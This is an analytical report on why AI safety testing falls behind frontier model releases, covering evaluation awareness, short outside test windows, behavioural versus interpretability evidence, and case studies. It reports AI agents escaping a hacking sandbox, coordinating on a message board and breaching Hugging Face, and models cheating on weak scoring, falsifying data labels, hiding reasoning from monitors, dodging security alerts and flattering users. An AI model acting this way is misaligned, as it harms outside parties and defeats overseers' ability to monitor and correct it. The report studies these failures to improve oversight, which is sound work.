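Some tests need people whom a company can't hire quickly at any price. In the biological and chemical tests of Mythos 5.2, participants spent up to 16 hours working with the model on a difficult scientific scenario, and experts graded their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare earths. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

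A sample of 16 people can reveal a large effect but can't measure it precisely. If the participants were a random sample of similar scientists, a result of 13 out of 16 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 57% to 93%. The result also relies on participants' opinions about what they could have done alone. To test directly whether a model raises people's success rate on such a task from 20% to 40%, a company would need about 80 people with the model and 80 without, by the formula above. At 16 hours each, that is more than 2,500 hours of skilled work, not including grading.

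Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's next danger threshold for biology, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed it. Writing the threshold down before the trial would solve that problem, whereas adding participants would not.

People also have to invent harder tests as models master the old ones. METR (2026) wanted a quick upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, so it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish the limit without more hard tasks. METR judged from other evidence, some of it supplied by Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

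Hacking tests have a similar shortage. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a benchmark built on serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Canal would have to buy information about them on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so fifty would cost $2.5 million to $5 million at those prices. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, described "a crisis in benchmarking" to Axios and suspects that some companies train their models on the public tests. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) also argues that better tools for measuring safety are urgently needed.

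When tests can no longer rule out a capability, companies rely on judgement. Anthropic had set scores below which it could easily rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher with the tools available then or soon after, but some thought it already could with sufficiently powerful tools. In one automated test, an experimental set of tools more than doubled the model's performance over the standard set. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers have not found the best way to use the model, and finding a better one takes skilled work.

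Testing also requires someone to review the results. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records of test runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search missed some runs with internet access, and that a later one found a fourth incident. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records, and a simple scan picked out 9.2 million of them for closer review. At five minutes each, a person would have needed around 380 working years to review them, so Anthropic had Claude do it.

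Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards for general use, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1 did. Software can start counting blocked requests on the first day. Anthropic also considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones, but checking that takes skilled human attackers.

Calendar time is a separate limit, because seeing what a model does on its second day of work requires running it for more than a day. More money can shorten the queue for tests, and a company with enough chips can run a thousand 24-hour tasks at once, but each task still takes 24 hours. If engineers need five rounds of repair and retesting, and each round includes a 24-hour task, the repair takes at least five days.

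### Testing again after every change

Most evaluations begin with a fixed version of the model. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as training a model, freezing it, evaluating it and then deploying it. It also notes that companies disclose little about how often they update a model after deployment. Every safety change produces a new version, which strictly speaking puts all earlier results in doubt.

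Suppose a company checks 100 kinds of behaviour after each change and wants to rule out a rise of one percentage point in each. At 3,800 runs per behaviour, the check takes 380,000 runs. If each run is a single question and answer costing one cent, the check costs $3,800, and the company can do it every night. If each run is a $10 agent task, the check costs $3.8 million, or nearly $200 million a year for weekly changes. A company that can afford to repeat all its tests of short conversations may still have to choose which longer tasks to repeat.

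Checking many behaviours also produces false alarms. At a 5% significance level, a harmless change will appear to alter about five behaviours out of 100, and someone has to investigate each. If the company sets a stricter standard that limits the chance of any false alarm across all 100 to about 5%, it needs about 2.4 times as many runs to keep the same chance of detecting a real change.

Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training, some with full safety training and some with the safeguards removed, and used the highest score from any version to assess dangerous abilities. This approach avoids repeating every test, because a company can cautiously assume that the final model is at least as capable as the best version tested. It doesn't work for safeguards or good behaviour, which later training can undo.

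Outside testers have more trouble keeping up with changes. METR (2026) assessed an early version of Mythos 5.2, and its published observations date from 23 September, about seven weeks before Anthropic released the model on 9 November. METR was estimating the model's ability to automate research, which may not have changed much in that time. An outside test of the model's safeguards from the same date would have been much weaker evidence about what the public received.

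A safety change can make the next test harder. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a question, Anthropic's coding product could pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the product recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Most evaluators connected to the model directly, where the same flag produced a refusal. They had to decide whether to count the refusal as a failure or send the question to the older model. Different choices would produce different scores for the same product.

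### Models that notice tests

Running a test more times makes the measurement more precise, but it doesn't correct for important differences between the test and real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

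Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks when it takes the situation to be real and in 0.1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the testers will measure a failure rate of about 0.5%. Even a million runs would only make that estimate more precise. If the model suspects a test in only half of its real tasks, it will misbehave in about 5% of them, ten times the rate the testers measured.

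This example is deliberately pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. To find cases where the suspicion does affect behavior, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examine records of simulated conversations and tasks, and had a judge score each record. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the choices made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

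*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how telling a model that it is being tested affects cheating. On a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, adding one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). On a wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice's impression was that it exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative, partly because such measurements are expensive. If they hold up, much of Fable 5.2's apparent improvement came from recognising traps.

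The same doubt applies to Anthropic's sandbox results. The fall from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 is much too large to be chance if the scenarios were reasonably varied. But training may have taught the newer model either to respect the limits of its sandbox or to recognise when it is being checked. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. After Mythos 5's misconduct in the hacking exercise, Anthropic and UK AISI both found that newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute between them over whether better training or awareness of the test was responsible.

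A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In the exercise, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage. But good behaviour in a test may still be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

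Money can help to some extent by letting a company build more realistic tests or replay real conversations, as OpenAI does. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried suppressing the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness and repeating some of its behaviour tests. If a model behaves worse with these signs suppressed, the ordinary tests probably made it look safer than it was. But suppressing them may also disturb other parts of the model's thinking, and researchers can suppress only the signs they have found. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

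*Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the policy research institute IAPS, says that much of what researchers know about models that deliberately underperform in tests comes from reading the models' written reasoning. It recommends that companies preserve this source of evidence. If models stop writing down their suspicions that they are being tested, testers will need access to the models' internal workings to detect those suspicions.

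### Claims that tests of behaviour may not support

A stronger argument is that behavioural tests cannot verify some safety claims at all. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, examine 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments, most from 2019 onwards. They argue that these instruments increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden goals, will not escape control and cannot cause a catastrophe. The usual evidence comes from evaluations and red teaming, which record only what a model does.

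The paper's central argument is that a model that hides a goal during testing produces the same record as a model that never had the goal, so testers can't tell the two apart however many such records they collect. The paper calls a safety claim "fragile", though not necessarily false, if independent testers can't reproduce the check under similar conditions or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it.

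According to the paper, behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has some ability, or to measure bias and robustness within set limits, but not to show that a model has no hidden goals and does not deceive. They are probably enough for most of the safety changes in a company's backlog. For example, a tester can learn a good deal about whether a filter blocks known attacks by watching what it blocks. But for training meant to remove a tendency to deceive, more runs of the same test may never clear the verification debt.

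How much a passed test shows depends on how good models are at hiding. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a model without one always passes the test. If a model with a hidden goal would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.1%. If it would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to 2.2%. Behavioural tests are therefore useful evidence against a clumsy deceiver, though they can never prove that a skilled one is absent. Nobody knows how often a new model with a hidden goal would pass, and greater ability and better recognition of tests both raise that rate.

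Seth and Sankarapu propose that outside testers also gather evidence from inside the model using mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations that produce a model's behaviour. The testers would train simple detectors, called linear probes, on the model's internal signals, alter particular signals to see what changes, and compare the model before and after a round of training. In one set of experiments the paper cites, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

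Those figures are less reassuring when deception is rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so roughly 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. According to the paper itself, interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap.

These methods also need access to the model's weights and internal signals, which independent testers did not routinely have under the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025 that the paper considers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to let some outside assessors work inside the companies. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that both are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Lawrence Chan, a former METR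 researcher, told Axios that when companies provide access voluntarily, testers have to "stay on [their] good side". Chan attributes short test periods, restricted connections and expensive benchmarks to that dependence.

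## How much time testers get as releases speed up

Outside testers depend on developers for access, so developers decide how long the testing can last. Since late 2024, most published test periods have lasted between three days and three weeks. They have not become steadily shorter, but models now come out much more often.

### Measuring a test window

A test window is the time from when testers get access to a model until its release. It differs from the time a company spends recruiting testers and the time testers spend working. For GPT-5, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The test window was four weeks, of which METR's evaluation took three. For GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before the March 2023 release, but its system card does not state how long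 any of them had access to the model.

The most useful collection of these figures is by miclchen, who compiled it with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and then made spot checks and corrections. Its entries for UK AISI and Apollo Research on Claude Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's own account. METR confirms that it received GPT-5 four weeks before release. The table adds GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A dash means these accounts give no clear figure.

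| Model | Released | Outside tester | Access before release | Time spent testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Invited experts | — | — |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Invited red teamers | About 10 weeks | — |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | At most 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | — | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |
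| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | At least 11 days | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | — | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US CAISI | — | At most a week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | Less than 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | — | 8 days |
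| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | — | 3 days |

The fairest comparison is of one tester's time with one company's models. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for o3 and GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. (OpenAI gives 15 days for o3, which agrees with METR's three weeks if OpenAI counted working days.) UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6. Both series are short, and the next release could reverse either trend.

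The four-week testing window for GPT-5 equals 20 business days, which the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Every later window in the table that has a clear figure is shorter.

The published testing times may not be typical, since many models had outside testing of undisclosed length, according to miclchen. They could be longer than usual, because companies have more reason to advertise a long testing period than a short one, or shorter than usual, because testers who felt rushed have a reason to publicise it. The collection's only entry for Google is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside testers had for "a number of weeks" in early 2024.

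A longer window can also mean testing an older model. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, as it later did with Claude Mythos 5.2. Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, but tested a near-final version that OpenAI describes as representative. If a developer keeps changing a model until launch, testers can't have both a long window and the final version. Testing a model's filters requires the final version, so a developer would have to stop changing the filters some time before launch.

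UK AISI could not verify GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public therefore had to rely solely on OpenAI's claim that the safeguards worked. This is somewhat overstated, since other red teamers had tested the launch configuration.

### The testing of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Three outside organisations had very little time to test it for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and some drew much firmer conclusions than others.

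UK AISI had access to an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 for three working days. It tested whether the model would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company and found no sabotage on its set of tasks. Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5.

In 2.3% of interactions, the model mentioned that it was being evaluated, down from about 11% for the two older models. But when UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either older model.

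UK AISI later confirmed that its findings from the snapshot also seemed representative of the final model, which removes one common weakness of early testing. It also warned that it had tried only a limited number of sabotage scenarios, and that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely or wait until it was confident it would not be caught. Three days of clean results are weak evidence against either possibility.

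The US testing body, CAISI, had one week to test, according to the passage miclchen quotes. Anthropic's system card lists CAISI's work under both biological weapons and hacking.

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, received early checkpoints on 24 and 26 January. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often said it was being tested. Apollo judged that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to design. It therefore gave no formal assessment. In a statement that Anthropic published in the system card, Apollo said its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

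Apollo's decision was unusually candid. It could truthfully have reported that it found no serious misbehaviour, and many readers would have taken that as a pass. Anthropic also deserves credit for publishing the statement, but it released the model ten days after Apollo received the second checkpoint, without the evidence Apollo had been unable to provide. Anthropic had its own tests and UK AISI's results to rely on, and it said it remained interested in further work with Apollo.

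More days alone would not have been enough, because Apollo needed new experiments. It could develop some of them between releases, to have them ready for the next model. However, a test that is realistic enough for one model may not be for its successor. The model mentioned testing often in Apollo's tests but rarely in UK AISI's, which suggests that test design matters a great deal, although the two organizations may also have used different versions of the model.

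Anthropic's own staff were also "under time pressure" when they used Opus 4.6 to repair its own tests. The company warns that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand if schedules stay this tight.

### Three days with GPT-6 Astra

Seven months later, Apollo faced the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. Apollo had three days to test the model, with fast access and a view of its written reasoning for two of them.

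Testers had enough time to run tens of thousands of tests on Astra. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs.

By the rule of three, 20,000 runs without a failure would ordinarily put the failure rate below 0.015%. But references to being evaluated appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high setting for reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the model showed so much awareness of being evaluated and there was so little time for testing.

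UK AISI also ran short of time. It estimated that Astra could solve competition maths problems about 31 minutes long without writing any reasoning that a monitor could read, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could not finish testing whether this ability would help Astra evade monitors during longer tasks, and it noted that limited time had made its analysis less thorough. In OpenAI's own related tests, Astra was told to carry out sabotage secretly, and it sometimes avoided triggering the alert that pages the security team.

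UK AISI did find time for a new, fully simulated test based on recent incidents in which models doing hacking exercises had attacked real software projects. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they forbade it more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and when OpenAI published the results on release day, UK AISI was still investigating how much this affected the model's behaviour.

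Testers can also cover less in the same number of days when a model is more capable. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some protections, then took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. An attempt of 41 hours would take up more than half of a tester's three days.

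### How often companies release models

OpenAI released GPT-4o 14 months after GPT-4, with one major revision, GPT-4 Turbo, in between. From July to November 2026, it launched models or updates at least five times. It released GPT-5.6 in July, updated it in August, and then released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, GPT-6 Sol and Luna 19 days later, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 just 73 days after Opus 4.5. Between May and November 2026 it released Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, or about one model a month. Google released models even faster that autumn. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Those four releases were about 16 days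 apart on average.

A short gap between releases doesn't force a company to test each model briefly, since it can test several at once. The average number of models in testing at any time is

*k* × *W* / *g*

where *k* is the number of companies, *W* is the test window and *g* is the number of days between each company's releases. If one company releases a model every 16 days and tests each for four weeks, it has just under two models in testing on average. A large developer can probably manage that.

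An outside tester has a harder time because it may work with several developers. If three companies each release a model every 30 days and each wants four weeks of testing, the tester needs nearly three full teams. With one team, it can give each model only ten days. Some short windows may reflect a shortage of testers as well as impatience at the companies, so lawmakers who required longer windows would also have to find more people to do the testing.

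Some of these releases are also small updates or cheaper versions, which need less new testing. GPT-6 Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the second most dangerous level of biological ability, so OpenAI skipped its tests for the most dangerous level, though it still tested Luna's behaviour.

Finding a mistake in a test can also take longer than the time between releases. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations because it had misconfigured the original runs. Astra had been out for 19 days by then, and OpenAI released Sol and Luna the same day. A similar error in a test of a safeguard against catastrophe could go unnoticed for just as long, though this one did not involve such a safeguard.

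### Press reports of shortened testing

Reports from inside OpenAI suggest that pressure to release had cut into testing time well before 2026. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* that the company had squeezed its main tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week. Employees told the paper that managers had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

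The employees' account can be true even though the table shows that outside red teamers had GPT-4o for about ten weeks. The red teamers worked with a series of snapshots at different stages of training and safety work, whereas the employees were describing a final round of internal tests. A company can truthfully report months of red teaming and still leave only days to test the version it intends to release.

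In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025), people familiar with the process told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had days for tests that had once taken months, and that some testers would have less than a week with o3. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one recalled that they found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. A week-long test would presumably have missed them, unless testers already knew where to look.

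OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR had three weeks with o3, so not every tester was rushed as badly as the article suggests. That doesn't refute the claim that others had less than one week, and METR itself described its time as "only three weeks".

OpenAI also told the newspaper that the checkpoints it tested were basically identical to the models it released. That may often be true, but a company can support the claim that late changes had little effect only by testing the final version as well.

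### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies let them relax their protections in response to a competitor. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

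Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision in a footnote. If a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because it would be adding little to the total risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

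There is a fair argument for such clauses. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second model prevent fewer attacks but still block some honest users. A company that held back alone might also have less influence over what the industry does next.

The argument for relaxing safeguards because another company's are weak is less convincing if the companies' models differ. A second model may be more capable or cheaper, or available to people who could not use the first. The argument also weakens each time a company uses it, since two companies that each relax in response to the other's weak safeguards can both end up with much less protection than either wanted.

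None of these clauses sets how long testing must last or openly permits shortening it. They could still add to verification debt, because a company that loosens its safeguards in response to a rival has made a safety change, probably in a hurry, that needs testing. OpenAI's conditions also require it to judge how strong its rival's safeguards are, which is hard to do from outside, especially if independent testers had only a few days with the rival's model.

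### How the companies respond

Developers reply that the final days before launch are only a small part of their testing. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 throughout its training, as it did Opus 4.6. Some snapshots scored higher on weapons-related tests and others on tests of hacking or working autonomously, so a single late test might have understated what the model could do. By launch, the company had far more evidence about the model's abilities than it could have gathered in a week.

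OpenAI automates much of the testing for safeguards that engineers finish shortly before release. When it previewed GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it had already used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, in Nvidia A100 equivalents, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That search would take one A100 about 80 years, but 10,000 of them could finish it in about three days. OpenAI planned to keep the search running after release, and to reproduce, fix and retest any jailbreaks that people reported.

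This can shorten the search for known kinds of attack without making it less thorough. The remaining debt is in testing the fixes. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help exploit software flaws. The company put fixes in place but, according to the system card published on release day, was still testing them against new and adapted attacks. Four private red-teaming organisations had found no serious jailbreak under OpenAI's criteria, which is reassuring about the system as a whole but does not show that each late fix would withstand attack.

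OpenAI has also begun to do some of its testing earlier. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, it required Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use them, then restricted internal use for an initial period. For the public launch, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations first and planned to release it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A few days of limited use would do little to answer the questions that Apollo and UK AISI had been unable to resolve.

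In November 2026, OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. This is credible because it had already slowed Astra that August, but OpenAI did not promise outside testers a minimum testing period. A slower release would help them only if OpenAI gave them some of the extra time and access to the version it planned to release. OpenAI could make this easy to check by publishing, with each model, the dates each tester had access and the date it last changed the model or its safeguards.

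## What happened when safety fixes shipped before they were tested

Three well-documented cases since April 2025 show what can go wrong when a company deploys a change without adequate testing. In one, the change was a fix to the containment around AI models that were practising hacking.

### OpenAI's containment fix of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models as agents, each in a sandbox meant to keep it off the internet and separate from the others. By early July, agents had been going online without permission and leaving one another messages on an improvised message board. On 4 July, their activity overloaded an internal service that supplied them with software.

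Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had taken control of the service. According to OpenAI's technical report, over 5 and 6 July the company revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness it had found, restricted what agents could request and rebuilt the service. It restarted the hacking evaluations on 7 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event or decision |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
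| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the message board; on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the outage |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI puts the fix in place |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents are online again and messaging one another |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
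| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face breach |

OpenAI has published little about how it tested the fix. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but doesn't say when, or whether this included the repaired version. The technical report records three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, about 12 hours after the rebuilt service came online. All three failed, but OpenAI doesn't say whether staff or agents made them. Even if they were a deliberate test, three failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 63% per attempt.

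The fix failed within about a day of the evaluations resuming. Agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The agents had been online for eleven and a half days when OpenAI received the alert of 19 July. Hugging Face had found the intrusion by then, but OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until a week after the breach, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

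### What a test of the containment would have needed

A quick check could have confirmed that the weakness OpenAI knew about was closed. But to find out whether the containment as a whole now worked, testers would have had to let capable agents try to escape under conditions much like the real evaluations.

A trial that used easy tasks and short runs would probably have looked reassuring. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

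The trial would also have needed many agents running at once. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July, of which roughly 1,200 used the main message board. One agent started that board and the rest found it. If one agent in 10,000 would start a board, a trial with 100 agents would have about a 1% chance of including one that did. Testing agents one at a time would have been even less useful, because an agent working alone has no other agents to write to.

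The model behind the agents that rebuilt the board was another reason to expect trouble, because OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when the first board and the unauthorised internet access were available. The July fix changed the agents' surroundings but not the habits they had learned in training. Testers would therefore have had to use that model, since an earlier one might have given up instead of rebuilding the board.

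Finally, the trial had to be set up so that no harm would result if the fix failed. The evaluations that resumed on 7 July were in effect a full-scale test of the fix, but with a possible route to the real internet and inadequate monitoring. OpenAI could have run the same agents for two days on a network with no outside connection and used decoy websites to record every attempt to get out. It could also have planted a harmless warning sign to check that an alert reached someone with the authority to stop the run.

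Two days is a short wait compared with the weeks many safety tests take. Ranking changes by risk would also have supported waiting, because this change affected the containment of models that were practising attacks. But nobody at OpenAI could have designed the whole test without knowing about the message board, and the leaders handling the July incident did not know about it.

### Other causes of the Hugging Face breach

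The breach had several other causes. Staff had come across the message board twice before the fix, in late May and on 27 June, and let the agents continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these discoveries as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. If the warnings had reached the right people, OpenAI would probably have designed a different fix, or stopped the evaluations before it needed one.

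OpenAI already had tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these evaluations. This helps explain why nobody noticed for so long, though not why the fix failed. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing their surroundings, and that agents adopted goals from one another's messages.

The untested fix was therefore one of several causes of the breach of 11 to 13 July. It mattered most in the decision to resume on 7 July, when OpenAI treated the containment as repaired without good evidence. A proper trial would probably have prevented the breach. But the fix would have passed a trial that checked only the weaknesses found on 5 July, and the breach might then have happened a few days later than it did.

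OpenAI was much more cautious afterwards. By the end of July, it had shut down the internal research model mainly responsible, along with others from the same family, and stopped training it. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment and checked its safeguards in smaller experiments. OpenAI said this significantly set back its research, and two days of testing in early July would have been far less disruptive.

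### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy was a general improvement to the model rather than a safety fix. It is included here because the company's tests missed this harmful side effect, and OpenAI has explained in unusual detail how that happened.

OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the reward based on their ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

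The update did well on OpenAI's test questions and with trial users. But OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training, so the trial could not provide independent evidence that the new reward was harmless.

Some expert testers sensed a problem, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI later called its decision to launch anyway "the wrong call".

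OpenAI did not test the model for sycophancy before release, although it had been discussing the risk for some time. It had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec also had a whole section on not being sycophantic.

A basic test would have been cheap. Testers could have written a few hundred conversations in which a user proposes a bad plan, then counted how often each version of the model endorsed it. If the old version endorsed the plan 20% of the time and the new one 30%, about 290 conversations per version would have been enough to detect the difference. At one cent an answer, the answers would have cost less than $6 in total, plus the cost of grading.

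OpenAI began releasing the update to users on Thursday 24 April and finished rolling it back the following Tuesday, so the error lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a brief fault could reach many of them.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It added sycophancy tests and said that behavioural problems, such as dishonesty or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch just as other safety risks could. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not done so in April because it expected the change to be subtle.

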